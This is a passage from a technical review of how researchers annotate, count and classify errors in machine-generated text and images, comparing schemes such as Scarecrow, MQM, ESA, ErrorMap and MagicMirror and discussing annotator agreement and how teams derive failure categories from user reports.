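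They disagree on every phrase. Scarecrow's readers don't look anything up, so they can't tell that "nine" is false. They mark "more than half", which is true, because it doesn't fit with "nine".

### Several ways to correct one sentence

An annotator could also correct the first sentence by changing "robins" to "blue tits", since the blue tits did lay nine eggs. But that would make the second sentence wrong, and Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, so here the annotator marks the number as the error. Sometimes two readings have equally few errors. One of their examples is "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points". Embiid played for the 76ers, so an annotator can fix the sentence by changing either the player or the team.

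van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, call this error ambiguity. Annotators look for the shortest path from the faulty text to a correct one, and there may be several. A team can set a fixed order of preference, split the error between two categories, mark both, or report such cases separately. None of these options reveals which mistake the system made. The same wrong sentence can come from a fault in the system or from a mistake in its data, and the text alone doesn't show which.

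Omissions are harder to annotate because there are no words to mark. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) adapted Thomson and Reiter's categories to sentences written from tables about politics, and counted omissions separately. Of 754 texts by T5-base, an older language model, 124 contained factual errors. Another 272 had no factual error but left something out, so a scheme that only marks words would have missed these omissions.

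Even when annotators agree on which errors to mark, researchers can count them in more than one way. Scarecrow gives each span one label but lets spans overlap, so one phrase can be marked with two errors. Dou and colleagues usually measured the share of words that each error type covered. When they counted spans instead, the models ranked differently on redundancy, self-contradiction and technical jargon.

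### How far do annotators agree?

Thomson and Reiter collected 21 basketball stories, averaging 289 words, generated by three systems. Three crowd workers annotated every story and found 418 errors, about 20 per story. These included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 other wrong words. Each story cost about $30 to annotate and took half an hour of a researcher's time. An automatic metric that extracts facts from the text and compares them with the data found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and could not detect the other types.

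The three workers' agreement on error types, measured by kappa, was 0.79. Thomson and Reiter calculated this after correcting annotations that broke their guidelines, which will have raised it. The figure also seems to leave out missed errors, since the published table of disagreements gives 0.79 when only the workers who marked an error are compared. Counting "no error" as a verdict too lowers kappa to about 0.58. At 117 of the 418 errors, one of the three workers had marked nothing, and Thomson and Reiter think that most of these were oversights. So people often miss errors, though they usually agree on the type of those they notice.

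Dou and colleagues found the same with Scarecrow, for which ten people read each paragraph. The readers marked over 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs of news text, some written by people and the rest by models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa, was above 0.7 for every type of error once the researchers set aside the mildest grammar errors.

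Some of these agreement figures are misleading. Alpha was 0.98 for encyclopedic errors, but only 12% of the words that at least one reader marked as encyclopedic errors received the same mark from a second reader. For off-prompt text, alpha was lower, at 0.71, but a second reader agreed on 61% of the marked words. Dou and colleagues point out that alpha can look too high for rare errors. This is probably because they averaged alpha across paragraphs, and paragraphs in which nobody marked such an error may have counted as perfect agreement.

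A single reader of generated text has been described as having high precision and low recall, meaning that most marks are right but many errors go unmarked. The low recall is clear, but the precision varies by type of error. Of the words that one reader marked as off-prompt, 88% were also marked that way by at least one of the other nine readers. For commonsense errors, the figure was 17%. The other 83% could be false alarms or subtle errors that nobody else spotted.

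The scheme revealed differences that a single quality score would hide. GPT-3 made fewer encyclopedic and commonsense errors than the smaller models, but it was no better at arithmetic. Errors also depended heavily on the settings for choosing each next word, so an error profile applies only to a model with particular settings. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely word, its text had more errors than that of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Adding a penalty on repeated words reduced GPT-3's errors to about the level of human writing.

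### Severity, and the schemes still in use

A plain count gives the false "nine" the same weight as the clumsy ending of the robin paragraph. Scarecrow's readers rate severity on three levels, but Dou and colleagues hardly use the ratings in their analysis. In machine translation, severity determines the score. Annotators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from 2014, mark each error, assign it to a category such as terminology or style, and grade it as major or minor. The usual score for a passage is

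$$\text{score} = -5\times\text{major errors} - 1\times\text{minor errors}$$

MQM needs trained specialists, and annotating a passage with it can cost about ten times as much as asking someone for an overall score. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler scheme, ESA, that drops MQM's error categories. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. ESA also has a tag for omissions. In the robin paragraph, an annotator using ESA would probably mark "nine" and the missing cat as major errors and the redundancy as a minor one.

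Those three errors score −11 under the MQM formula. A text containing the paragraph twice would score −22, although it would be no less accurate. This is one reason Kocmi and colleagues prefer the annotator's own score.

They tested ESA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human, which already had expert MQM annotations, and had a new team of professionals repeat the MQM annotation. Both ESA and the repeated MQM ranked 94.9% of the pairs of translators in the same order as the original annotation. Error counts varied much more. The original annotators marked 3.37 errors per passage, the new MQM team marked 0.53, and two groups using ESA marked 0.45 and 1.00. In all four cases, about two-thirds of the errors were minor. Error counts from different annotators are therefore not comparable, even under the same scheme, but the rankings can still agree.

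ESA saves work but makes failures harder to sort, because annotators mark where a translation is wrong and how badly, but not what kind of error it is. Someone can classify the marked spans later, which is easier than finding them.

MQM and ESA are still in use. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) proposes a collaborative version of MQM, and *Contrastive ESA* (2026) extends ESA to judging several translations at once. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes error marking as laborious, but more useful for improving a system than an overall score. Models now do some of the annotation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), a model proposes the error spans and a person corrects them.

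In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) taught a translation model at the AI company Cohere to detect errors. A judge model supplied the ESA-style and MQM-style tags they used. Training on human labels alone had barely improved on the baseline, perhaps because the labels were inconsistent.

The other two schemes are mainly of historical interest, although Sundararajan and colleagues still used Thomson and Reiter's categories in 2024. Scarecrow reflects the weaknesses of models at the time, when small ones like GPT-2 often wrote text too incoherent to contradict itself.

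### From a missing taxonomy to an automatic one

van Miltenburg and colleagues originally planned to compile a general taxonomy of errors in generated text from published research. They gave up because there was too little to compile. In three conferences on text generation, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020, they found 71 papers that presented a system and could have included an error analysis. Only five did, and more than half of the 71 mentioned no errors at all. They blame page limits and the amount of work involved, among other things.

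In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to annotate and classify errors. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is a taxonomy they built with it. The method starts from benchmark results in which the failures are already known from a score or an answer key.

An analyst model, gpt-oss-120b, examines one wrong answer at a time. It also receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It uses these to list what a correct answer needs, then checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant words. Finally, it gives the first major error a short label.

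For example, one problem was to find all positive integers that satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The tested model found all three but put only one in its final answer. The analyst listed six requirements, including a full search and a complete list of solutions, and labelled the error "Incomplete solution set".

The second stage uses only the labels. The analyst model reads a batch of them, proposes up to 25 categories with descriptions, and revises these as it reads further batches. It then assigns every label to one category. The same procedure can divide each category again, up to three levels deep.

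For ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used results from 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, around 7,000 in all, and obtained 17 top-level categories. According to their detailed statistics, these were the most common:

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
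| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |

In the paper's main list of error categories, supposedly ordered by frequency, logical reasoning comes first and misinterpreted specifications fifth. The order depends on the choice of benchmarks. On three hard exams (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), logical reasoning accounted for 35% of errors and missing elements for only 8%. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call software tools correctly, so the overall share of each error type doesn't represent ordinary use.

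Missing elements occurred in 82 of the 83 models, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider them neglected in research. Sundararajan and colleagues' count of omissions supports this. But whether an answer counts as missing something also depends on what the benchmark's reference answer includes. Asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats. The reference answer also lists a dozen inactive ingredients, so the answer failed and the analyst recorded an omission, although it would have satisfied many people who asked that question.

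Ashury-Tahan and colleagues demonstrate two uses of ErrorMap. First, developers can use it to compare versions of a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of general benchmarks, and ErrorMap showed that Pro made far fewer computation errors and left fewer arguments incomplete. Second, benchmark makers can use it to see what their benchmark tests. For GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, ErrorMap produced roughly the same mix of categories as an earlier manual analysis, which had found 39% reasoning errors and 35% gaps in knowledge. This match is encouraging, but the two analyses may still have placed individual answers in different categories.

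### What the first major error hides

The analyst names only the first major error because an early mistake often causes the later ones. This makes sense for a calculation, where a wrong second step makes everything after it wrong. It works less well for the robin paragraph, where the wrong number of eggs and the missing cat are unrelated errors. The analyst would probably report the number, and the omission would not be counted.

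The rule can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. Suppose that out of 100 summaries, 60 contain a wrong number, 50 leave out a loss, and 40 of these do both. If the wrong number always comes first, the method counts 60 number errors and 10 omissions. After a developer fixes all the number errors, the method counts 50 omissions, an apparent fivefold increase, although the model leaves out as much as before. TIDE avoids this problem by measuring each type of error separately.

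Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left out many tasks in which a model answers without an explanation, such as classification, because a single wrong letter gives ErrorMap almost no text to analyse. The taxonomy therefore describes failures in which the model shows some working, which may be an incomplete record of how it reached its answer.

One analyst model produced all the published results. To check it, a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed the analyses and accepted about 91% of them. It also chose the assigned category over a randomly picked alternative 92% of the time, but this test is easy because a random category will often be obviously wrong. For example, choosing between "computation error" and "inappropriate refusal" is much easier than choosing between "computation error" and "counting error". By the paper's own measure, the taxonomy covered 95.2% of the failures.

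The analyst's labels also depended on its instructions. The team reworded the prompt and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. In 45 pairs the labels expressed the same basic idea, in 30 they differed only in how specific they were, and in 25 they named different errors. The categories were more consistent than the labels, with 88% reappearing under a reworded prompt and a larger sample, although only 52% did with a different, smaller model and a smaller sample. An overall error profile is therefore more trustworthy than the diagnosis of any one answer.

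### Do the model's explanations match people's?

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, tested a similar method against human analyses. They examined 297 failures from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, maths and question answering, and wrote down what was wrong with each. Several models then did the same without seeing these notes, and another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each explanation matched the human one. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, matched the human explanation in 69% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 66%.

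These figures are well below the 91% for ErrorMap, but the two studies used different failures, models and tests. ErrorMap's reviewer read a finished explanation and accepted or rejected it, whereas Chirkova and colleagues compared two explanations written independently. A reviewer can easily accept a plausible explanation that a person would not have given. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model is wrong, because one failure can have two correct descriptions. Claude's verdicts also contain some errors. On a sample of 50 pairs, strong commercial models agreed with people 85–90% of the time.

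Agreement varied widely around the average. GPT-4o matched people on 94% of failures in a task that turns pizza orders into code, but on only 19% for questions from lifestyle forums. In one case, a program that checked for the exact reference text, a name in Russian, marked an answer wrong because the model had written the name in English. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra details in the answer, but extra text can't stop a program from finding the reference text.

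Grouping the explanations was harder still. The model takes them one at a time and either adds each to an existing group or starts a new one. Chirkova and colleagues compared the model's groups with their own using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical groups. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data, where each issue was a paraphrase of a known type, but only 0.14 on the real failures. Part of the gap comes from wrong explanations in the first step. Another part arises because people can reasonably group the same issues in different ways, so two careful analysts may give a developer quite different lists of failure modes for the same outputs.

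### Can grouping by input explain a failure?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that methods which sort questions, such as EvalTree, can't show why a model failed, because a wrong answer to one question can have many causes. In the earlier question, a robin has five eggs in each of three nests and a cat eats four. A model that answers 12 has probably miscalculated 15 − 4, while one that answers 1 has probably overlooked two of the nests. EvalTree would put both failures in the same branch, although they need different fixes.

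The topic or skill a question tests doesn't determine how a model gets it wrong. As evidence, the team reports that about 44% of the errors on the three hard exams had little to do with reasoning. Half of these were computation errors, which a maths exam is arguably meant to catch, but the general point still holds.

Reading an answer doesn't reveal what caused its error. ErrorMap prompts its analyst to describe the weakness in the model's thinking, but the analyst can only guess at this from the text. In one of Chirkova and colleagues' cases, an answer broke off because it had reached the maximum length, and GPT-4o described it as an incomplete overview. The description was true, but a developer might have responded by retraining the model when raising the limit would have been enough.

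Sundararajan and colleagues show that examining inputs can help find the cause of errors. They first marked errors in the generated sentences, then looked for problems in the input tables. Some tables put several candidates and their votes in a single cell, and others left out a figure that the sentence needed. When the team repaired these tables and ran the models again, factual errors fell by 57–62% for two T5 models and by 52–76% for two Llama 2 models. Because the team started with tables that had produced errors, some of these errors might have disappeared after any change to the input. Making harmless changes to the same tables would show how many. Even so, this is better evidence of a cause than a label on the question or the answer, because the team changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

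## How are defects in generated images annotated and classified?

*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides defects in generated images into two types. A prompt mismatch is a conflict between the image and the prompt, such as a missing object or a wrong count. An artifact is a visual flaw that does not depend on the prompt, such as fused fingers. If the prompt asks for a woman with blue eyes, green eyes are a mismatch, while misshapen eyes are an artifact.

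### Two standards instead of one

TIDE measures all six types of detector error against labelled objects. Annotators of generated images judge mismatches by comparing the image with the prompt, and they judge artifacts by their own knowledge of how hands, bicycles and shadows should look.

A prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, which makes some mismatches hard to define. Zhang and colleagues count extra objects that the prompt doesn't mention as mismatches. Taken literally, that would make a fence behind "three red birds" a defect, so annotators have to judge which additions matter.

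Whether something counts as an artifact also depends partly on the prompt. A face with both eyes on one side is a flaw in a photo but not in a cubist portrait, and Zhang and colleagues tell annotators not to mark intentional stylisation. Garbled letters on a shop in the background are an artifact, but if the prompt specified the words on the sign, they also fail to follow the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues classified defects in 30,096 pictures from four recent generators as artifacts or mismatches with the prompt. About 25% of the pictures had no defect, 36% had only artifacts, 16% had only mismatches and 23% had both. A check for mismatches alone would therefore pass the 36% that had only artifacts.

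### Twenty-seven failure modes, one per prompt

FineGRAIN, a benchmark by Hayes and colleagues, mostly covers mismatches between prompt and image. They analysed user complaints about image generators, sorted them into 11 broad failure types and split these into 27 specific modes. For each mode, they wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke it. Five models each generated an image for every prompt, about 3,750 images in all, and a person marked each image as a pass or a fail.

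The table gives the percentage of passes for some of the modes.

| Failure mode | Flux | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding (the right colour on the right object) | 93 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Abstract concepts | 92 | 85 | 88 | 73 | 69 |
| Human anatomy in motion | 79 | 48 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 | 18 | 46 |
| Reversed relations, such as a unicorn riding a man | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
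| Object counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 27 modes | 51 | 40 | 31 | 24 | 21 |

An overall score would not show most of this. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did as well as any model on colour but never drew a moving person correctly. Flux had the best average but passed 7 of 28 negation prompts, while SDXL, the weakest model overall, passed 13. That difference could be due to chance.

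The zeros also come from small samples. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would still fail 28 prompts in a row about 5% of the time. They also depend on how hard the prompts are. "Long text" scores zero because its prompts ask for whole paragraphs on a sign. When Hayes and colleagues varied the length of the requested text, the five models' average success rate fell from 52% for three tokens to 14% for ten, 1% for twenty and zero for fifty.

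In a similar test of counting, Flux succeeded on 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three. These figures are surprisingly low, given that people accepted 73% of Flux's pictures on GenEval. This may be because "two objects" means two kinds of object, each with its own number, as in the sample prompt "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas".

Hayes and colleagues assigned each prompt a single failure mode so that developers could tell what a low score meant. With a prompt like "six oval stones", a low score could mean that there were five stones or that the stones were round. If the prompt tests only counting, a low score means the count was wrong. However, because each picture is judged only on its assigned failure mode, the data can't be used to measure how often a picture with the wrong count also has a malformed hand.

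The separation is also incomplete in places. For prompts about human actions, the judge checks both what the person is doing and whether the anatomy is deformed, so it could mark a correct handstand as a failure because of a sixth finger. The "surreal" mode is defined as bizarre elements that nobody requested, but its sample prompt is for an image of a tarantula in glasses taking an exam.

### Judging the 27 modes automatically

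FineGRAIN's automatic check works much like TIFA, but with a question template for each failure mode. For the fruit prompt, Llama 3 70B, a language model, generates questions about the number of apples and the number of bananas. Molmo 72B, a vision-language model, answers them from the image, and Llama compares the answers with the prompt and gives a verdict with a reason. The questions leave out the expected number because, for some failure modes, vision-language models given the prompt were more likely to label the image as matching it.

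On average, this check agreed with people on 67.4% of pictures, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a pass mark of 0.9. Hayes and colleagues describe the check as near-human on counting and long text, but people failed every picture in those two categories, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them perfectly. On "surreal" prompts, the check disagreed with people more than half the time.

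In a separate comparison over the 750 prompts, the verdicts of three vision-language models matched human judgments 74–77% of the time. This is a modest result, because people marked about two-thirds of the pictures as failures, so answering "fail" every time would give about 67% agreement.

### Dots, labels, tags and boxes

A pass or fail label for a whole image doesn't show where an artifact is. RichHF-18K, a dataset that Liang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to record the location of defects. Annotators marked defects with points, which the team turned into two heat maps, one for artifacts and one for mismatches with the prompt. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the size of each hot spot depends on a chosen radius, not on the extent of the defect. The points also don't distinguish a bad hand from a bad shadow.

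In *MagicMirror*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) labelled the kind of artifact but not its position. Their labels have three levels. The first is "normal" or "artifact". The second divides artifacts into problems with human anatomy, animal anatomy, object shape, the attributes of elements and the interactions between elements, with a small category for everything else. The third gives specific types within these categories. Under human anatomy, for example, "hand structure deformity" means an abnormal number of fingers or unreasonable joint angles. Under interactions, "abnormal element overlap" covers one solid object passing through another.

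The team labelled 343,269 pictures and found artifacts in 49% of them. That figure depends partly on the rules for annotators. A picture counts as normal if the annotator can't spot a problem within three seconds, so less noticeable defects are in effect allowed. Annotators also ignore errors in text and usually mark only the two most obvious problems. Zhang and colleagues' annotators looked over each picture twice, spent about two minutes on it, and found artifacts in 59% of pictures. The generators also differ, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

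In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), annotators tag both objects and regions. A language model reads the instruction and lists the objects the picture should contain, and annotators tick those that are missing, wrong or distorted. Software also divides the picture into numbered segments, and annotators tick the ones with visible flaws. If neither list covers a problem, they can describe it or draw a box. Annotators who give less than full marks have to tag or describe a reason.

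Ticking an object tag is quicker than drawing, but the tag doesn't distinguish between the two types of defect. If an annotator ticks "dog", the dog may be missing, which is a mismatch, or it may have five legs, which is an artifact. The separate scores for prompt relevance and artifacts help to tell these apart, but only for the image as a whole.

ImagenWorld also covers image editing, where the original picture is a third standard for judging the output. An edited picture can be free of artifacts and still fail because the model has replaced the whole scene. The models OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit drew an entirely new picture in about 17% of editing tasks, compared with 0.6% for IC-Edit, which was built for local edits.

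The table compares the main datasets. GenBlemish-27K comes from Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation*.

| Dataset | Size | What annotators mark | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K | About 18,000 pictures | Points | Artifact or mismatch |
| MagicData340K (from *MagicMirror*) | 343,269 pictures | The whole picture | Three levels of artifact labels |
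| ImagenWorld | 20,000 annotations | Listed objects and segments | Four scores, plus tags |
| GenBlemish-27K | 6,025 pictures, 27,507 regions | The centre of each distortion | 12 kinds of distortion |
| SDG-30K (from Zhang and colleagues) | 30,096 pictures | A box around each defect | Artifact or mismatch, with a description |

GenBlemish-27K replaces the variable radius with a fixed one, equal to a twentieth of the image's height. This makes the regions uniform, but a small defect such as a bent fingertip gets the same size circle as a large one such as a melted car.

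### Do annotators mark the same places?

To test agreement, Zhang and colleagues had 16 new annotators mark the test pictures again. They matched the new boxes to the original ones of the same type and calculated

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{matched boxes}}{\text{boxes in the first set}+\text{boxes in the second set}}$$

The agreement score is the share of all boxes that have a match. If one person draws four boxes, another draws six and two pairs match, then four of the ten boxes are matched and the score is 0.4. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least 0.5, a threshold also used for object detectors. The score was 0.28 for artifacts and 0.41 for mismatches, so most boxes had no counterpart in the other group's annotations.

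Some of this disagreement is about where a box's edges should go. When the required overlap was only 0.1, the scores rose to 0.46 and 0.56. A shift of a few pixels matters less for mismatch boxes, which are on average about ten times as large as artifact boxes. Annotators may also box different objects for the same defect, a problem that object detection doesn't have. If a picture shows three birds instead of two, one annotator may box all three and another only the bird that seems extra, and their boxes may overlap by only a third.

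About half of the boxes have no match even at the loose threshold, so people also notice different defects. When the original annotators found no artifact in an image, the new annotators agreed 77% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues treat the human scores as an upper bound for their own defect detector, a vision-language model trained on the original boxes. But one version of the detector scored 0.29 on artifacts, slightly above people. The detector had learned the original annotators' habits about what to mark and how tightly to draw the boxes, whereas the 16 new annotators had not taken part in the original labelling, so its higher score doesn't mean that it detects defects better than people do.

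Annotators agree more closely on overall scores. In ImagenWorld, three people rated each picture, and the rank correlation between one person's scores and the average of the other two was 0.64 for artifacts and 0.67 for prompt relevance. But two people can give a picture the same low score for different reasons, so these correlations don't show that they would tag the same regions.

Several annotators marked each region in GenBlemish-27K, and Shen and colleagues report that the majority verdict matched an expert's more than 95% of the time. This checks the final labels but doesn't show how often individual annotators agreed, because a majority vote removes many of their differences.

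### Can judge models find artifacts?

A prompt can't be used to list every artifact to check for, since almost anything in a picture can be malformed. Wang and colleagues tested several models on a set of pictures, half of which had artifacts. GPT-4o found 32% of the defective pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 80%, but only 56% of the pictures it flagged were defective, compared with 50% if it had flagged every picture. A smaller model, trained on the team's own labels, found 64%, and 78% of the pictures it flagged were defective. It was trained on pictures from generators released by 2024, so it may go out of date, as GenEval's detector did.

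Newer judges seem to have the opposite weakness from GPT-4o. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 reported an artifact in 88% of the pictures where annotators had marked none, and Gemini 3 Pro in 92%. They scored 0.74 and 0.73 for detecting whether a picture has an artifact, where 1 is perfect. But a judge that flagged every picture would also score about 0.74 if artifacts are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset.

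Some of these extra reports may be real flaws that people missed. The wording of the task probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues asked for a detailed analysis and a box for every defect, which may make a model more likely to report defects. When Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a score instead, it scored artifacts more leniently than people did and prompt relevance more strictly.

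### Why do hands account for so many defects?

In GenBlemish-27K, hands make up 46.8% of marked distortions and faces another 15.7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that drawing people in detail remains hard even for advanced models. That is plausible, but these shares also depend on how many of the pictures show people.

Suppose each picture of a person has one bad hand on average, and every picture has one other distortion. If 88 pictures out of 100 show people, hands account for 88 of 188 distortions, or 47%. If only 30 show people, the share falls to 23%, although the generator draws hands as badly as before.

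The frequency of a defect also depends on what is counted. GenBlemish-27K counts regions, so a person with two deformed hands can add two to the total. Wang and colleagues count pictures, and 32% of their pictures with artifacts have the "hand structure deformity" label. The true share with deformed hands is probably higher, because annotators could label a person with more than three defects as "abnormal human anatomy" without labeling the hands separately.

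The share of visible hands that are malformed would be a more useful figure, but even that can mislead if a generator rarely draws difficult hands. Wang and colleagues noticed that some models produced images with the hands hidden or the subject missing, which lowers the number of artifacts. Their benchmark therefore uses another model to check that the requested subject is present, and counts a picture without it as a failure. They also suspect that FLUX.1-dev beat some newer models partly because it draws people in common, stable poses.

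### Missed requests and introduced errors

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) applies a similar division to four commercial generators, separating requests that the model missed from errors that it introduced. The 48 prompts describe real photographs, and a language model selected them as the hardest to draw.

For each picture, GPT-5.4 Pro writes a list of weighted criteria. Positive criteria cover what the prompt asked for, and negative criteria cover flaws that the generator might have added. Gemini 3.1 Pro then decides which criteria apply and gives each failure one of 11 codes. The final score is

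$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\;100\times\frac{\text{points earned}-\text{penalties}}{\text{points possible}}\right)$$

The table shows the most frequent codes, with the number of times each occurred.

| Model | Score | Missed requests | Introduced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 | Miscount 9, spatial relation 7 | Garbled text 16, broken geometry 12, invented element 9 |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | Miscount 8, missing element 4 | Garbled text 19, broken geometry 16, impossible physics 7 |
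| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | Missing element 24, garbled text 12 | Garbled text 27, broken geometry 24, invented element 12 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | Garbled text 20, miscount 12 | Garbled text 29, broken geometry 27, invented element 15 |

Abdoli and colleagues emphasise miscounts as the main weakness of the two leading models. That holds for missed requests, but when introduced errors are included, garbled text was the most frequent code for every model. This is partly due to the choice of prompts, because asking for legible text was one of the criteria for counting a prompt as hard. The choice of pictures similarly affects the share of defects involving hands.

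The two columns also overlap. One prompt describes four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. Hunyuan's image has three boys and garbled numbers, and it scored 13.7. It lost 10 points for the missing boy under "exactly four young boy swimmers" and another 8 under "all four swimmers are shown preparing to dive". Counting him only once, by restoring the 8 points, would raise the score to 29.4. The image also lost 10 points for the garbled numbers as a missed request, and probably another 4 for them as an introduced error.

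The weights also vary between models because GPT-5.4 Pro wrote new criteria for each picture, although Abdoli and colleagues intended each requirement to have the same weight for all four models. Hunyuan lost 10 points for garbled block numbers, while Ideogram lost 9 and Gemini 8. No people checked the verdicts, which came from a model in the same family as the top-ranked generator. The large gap between the two leading models and the other two is probably real, but the 2.5-point gap between Gemini and FLUX.2 means little with one picture per prompt.

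### One picture under three schemes

Suppose someone asks for a photo of a woman with blue eyes holding two robins, next to a sign that reads "FRESH EGGS". The picture has six defects. Applying the written rules of three schemes to it would probably give these labels:

| Defect | Zhang and colleagues' boxes | *MagicMirror* labels | Abdoli and colleagues' codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her eyes are green | Mismatch | None | Wrong attribute or broken constraint |
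| There are three robins | Mismatch | None | Miscount |
| The sign reads "FRESH EGGGS" | Mismatch or artifact | None | Garbled text, perhaps twice |
| One hand has six fingers | Artifact | Hand structure deformity | Broken geometry |
| A robin's foot passes through her wrist | Artifact | Abnormal element overlap | Broken geometry or impossible physics |
| Her shadow falls towards the sun | Artifact | Probably none | Impossible physics |

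The *MagicMirror* annotator ignores the first three defects because they concern the prompt or the text. The shadow would have its own label, but the annotator normally stops after the two most obvious problems. The picture therefore has six defects under the other scheme and two under *MagicMirror*. If a developer corrected the eyes, the number of robins and the spelling, the *MagicMirror* labels wouldn't change.

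The text on the sign is the hardest defect to classify. Zhang and colleagues list garbled text as an artifact, but a worked example they gave Gemini labels a sign without the requested words as a mismatch. Abdoli and colleagues use a single code for garbled text, which can count as a missed request, an introduced error or both. FineGRAIN avoids this choice by treating text as a separate failure mode, but it would need separate prompts for the eyes, the robins and the hand.

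## How do teams build failure categories from conversations and agent runs?

Annotators of generated images usually work from categories that researchers have defined. A team that runs a chatbot or an agent often has to work out its own failure categories from conversations, complaints and traces (full records of an agent's steps).

### Where the reports come from

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build applications on language models, including banking chatbots and tools that turn questions into database queries. The interviewees described an endless cycle in which a colleague or early user finds a case that doesn't work, someone adds a rule to the prompt, and the team tries a few examples to see whether the rule helps. One spent two months adjusting prompts until the team "just had to settle". The interviewees often kept their test cases in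 informal lists, sorted by difficulty, by whether a question was off-topic, or by how sensitive it was. These categories group inputs, so they can show which kinds of questions a chatbot fails on but not how it fails.

Five interviews can't show how common this is, but *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey with similar results. About 75% of the surveyed teams with agents in production had no formal benchmark and relied on comparisons between versions and on feedback from experts and users.

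User feedback is more useful when it includes what the user wanted. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to report on their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. Each report linked a conversation to the student's purpose, a note on how it went, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Two researchers then coded 194 conversations, counting one as a failure only if the note or rating showed that the student had not reached their goal. They found 45 failures (23%). In 15 of these, ChatGPT had misread the request. Ten never reached a usable answer despite repeated prompting, seven contained factual errors, one ended in a refusal, and one lacked proper sources. In the other 11, the student was dissatisfied but the researchers could not tell why.

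One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted that about 10% of the information was inaccurate. Without that note, the conversation would have looked like a success. But the rule does not count a false statement as a failure if the student believed it, so the true number of conversations with factual errors is probably higher than seven, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge.

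People who run models on their own computers report quite different problems. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,302 issues that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had posted on GitHub. A keyword search and two rounds of reading left 705 confirmed failures. In 61.1% of them the program crashed, and in 33.9% it ran but gave wrong or poor output. The rest were hangs and slow performance.

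The researchers labelled symptoms and causes separately. Faults in the software environment, such as incompatible versions, caused 45.7% of the failures, and users' own settings caused another 25.4%; retraining the model would fix neither. Two annotators labelled each issue, with a kappa above 0.92. They could also read error logs and the maintainers' replies, which are much better evidence of a cause than a model's answer alone. The share of crashes may be too high because the search terms included "crash", "error" and "exception", while a complaint about dull or repetitive answers might contain none of the search terms.

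The two studies list mostly different failures, mainly because the students used ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs, so they never had to install anything. A team that builds its categories from one source of reports will miss failures that people report elsewhere.

### Criteria that change during reading

Even with good reports, people often don't know what they count as a failure until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners as they graded the outputs of a language model that extracted names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift.

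Two participants required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this of only most items. This looser criterion could lower the failure rate even though the model is the same.

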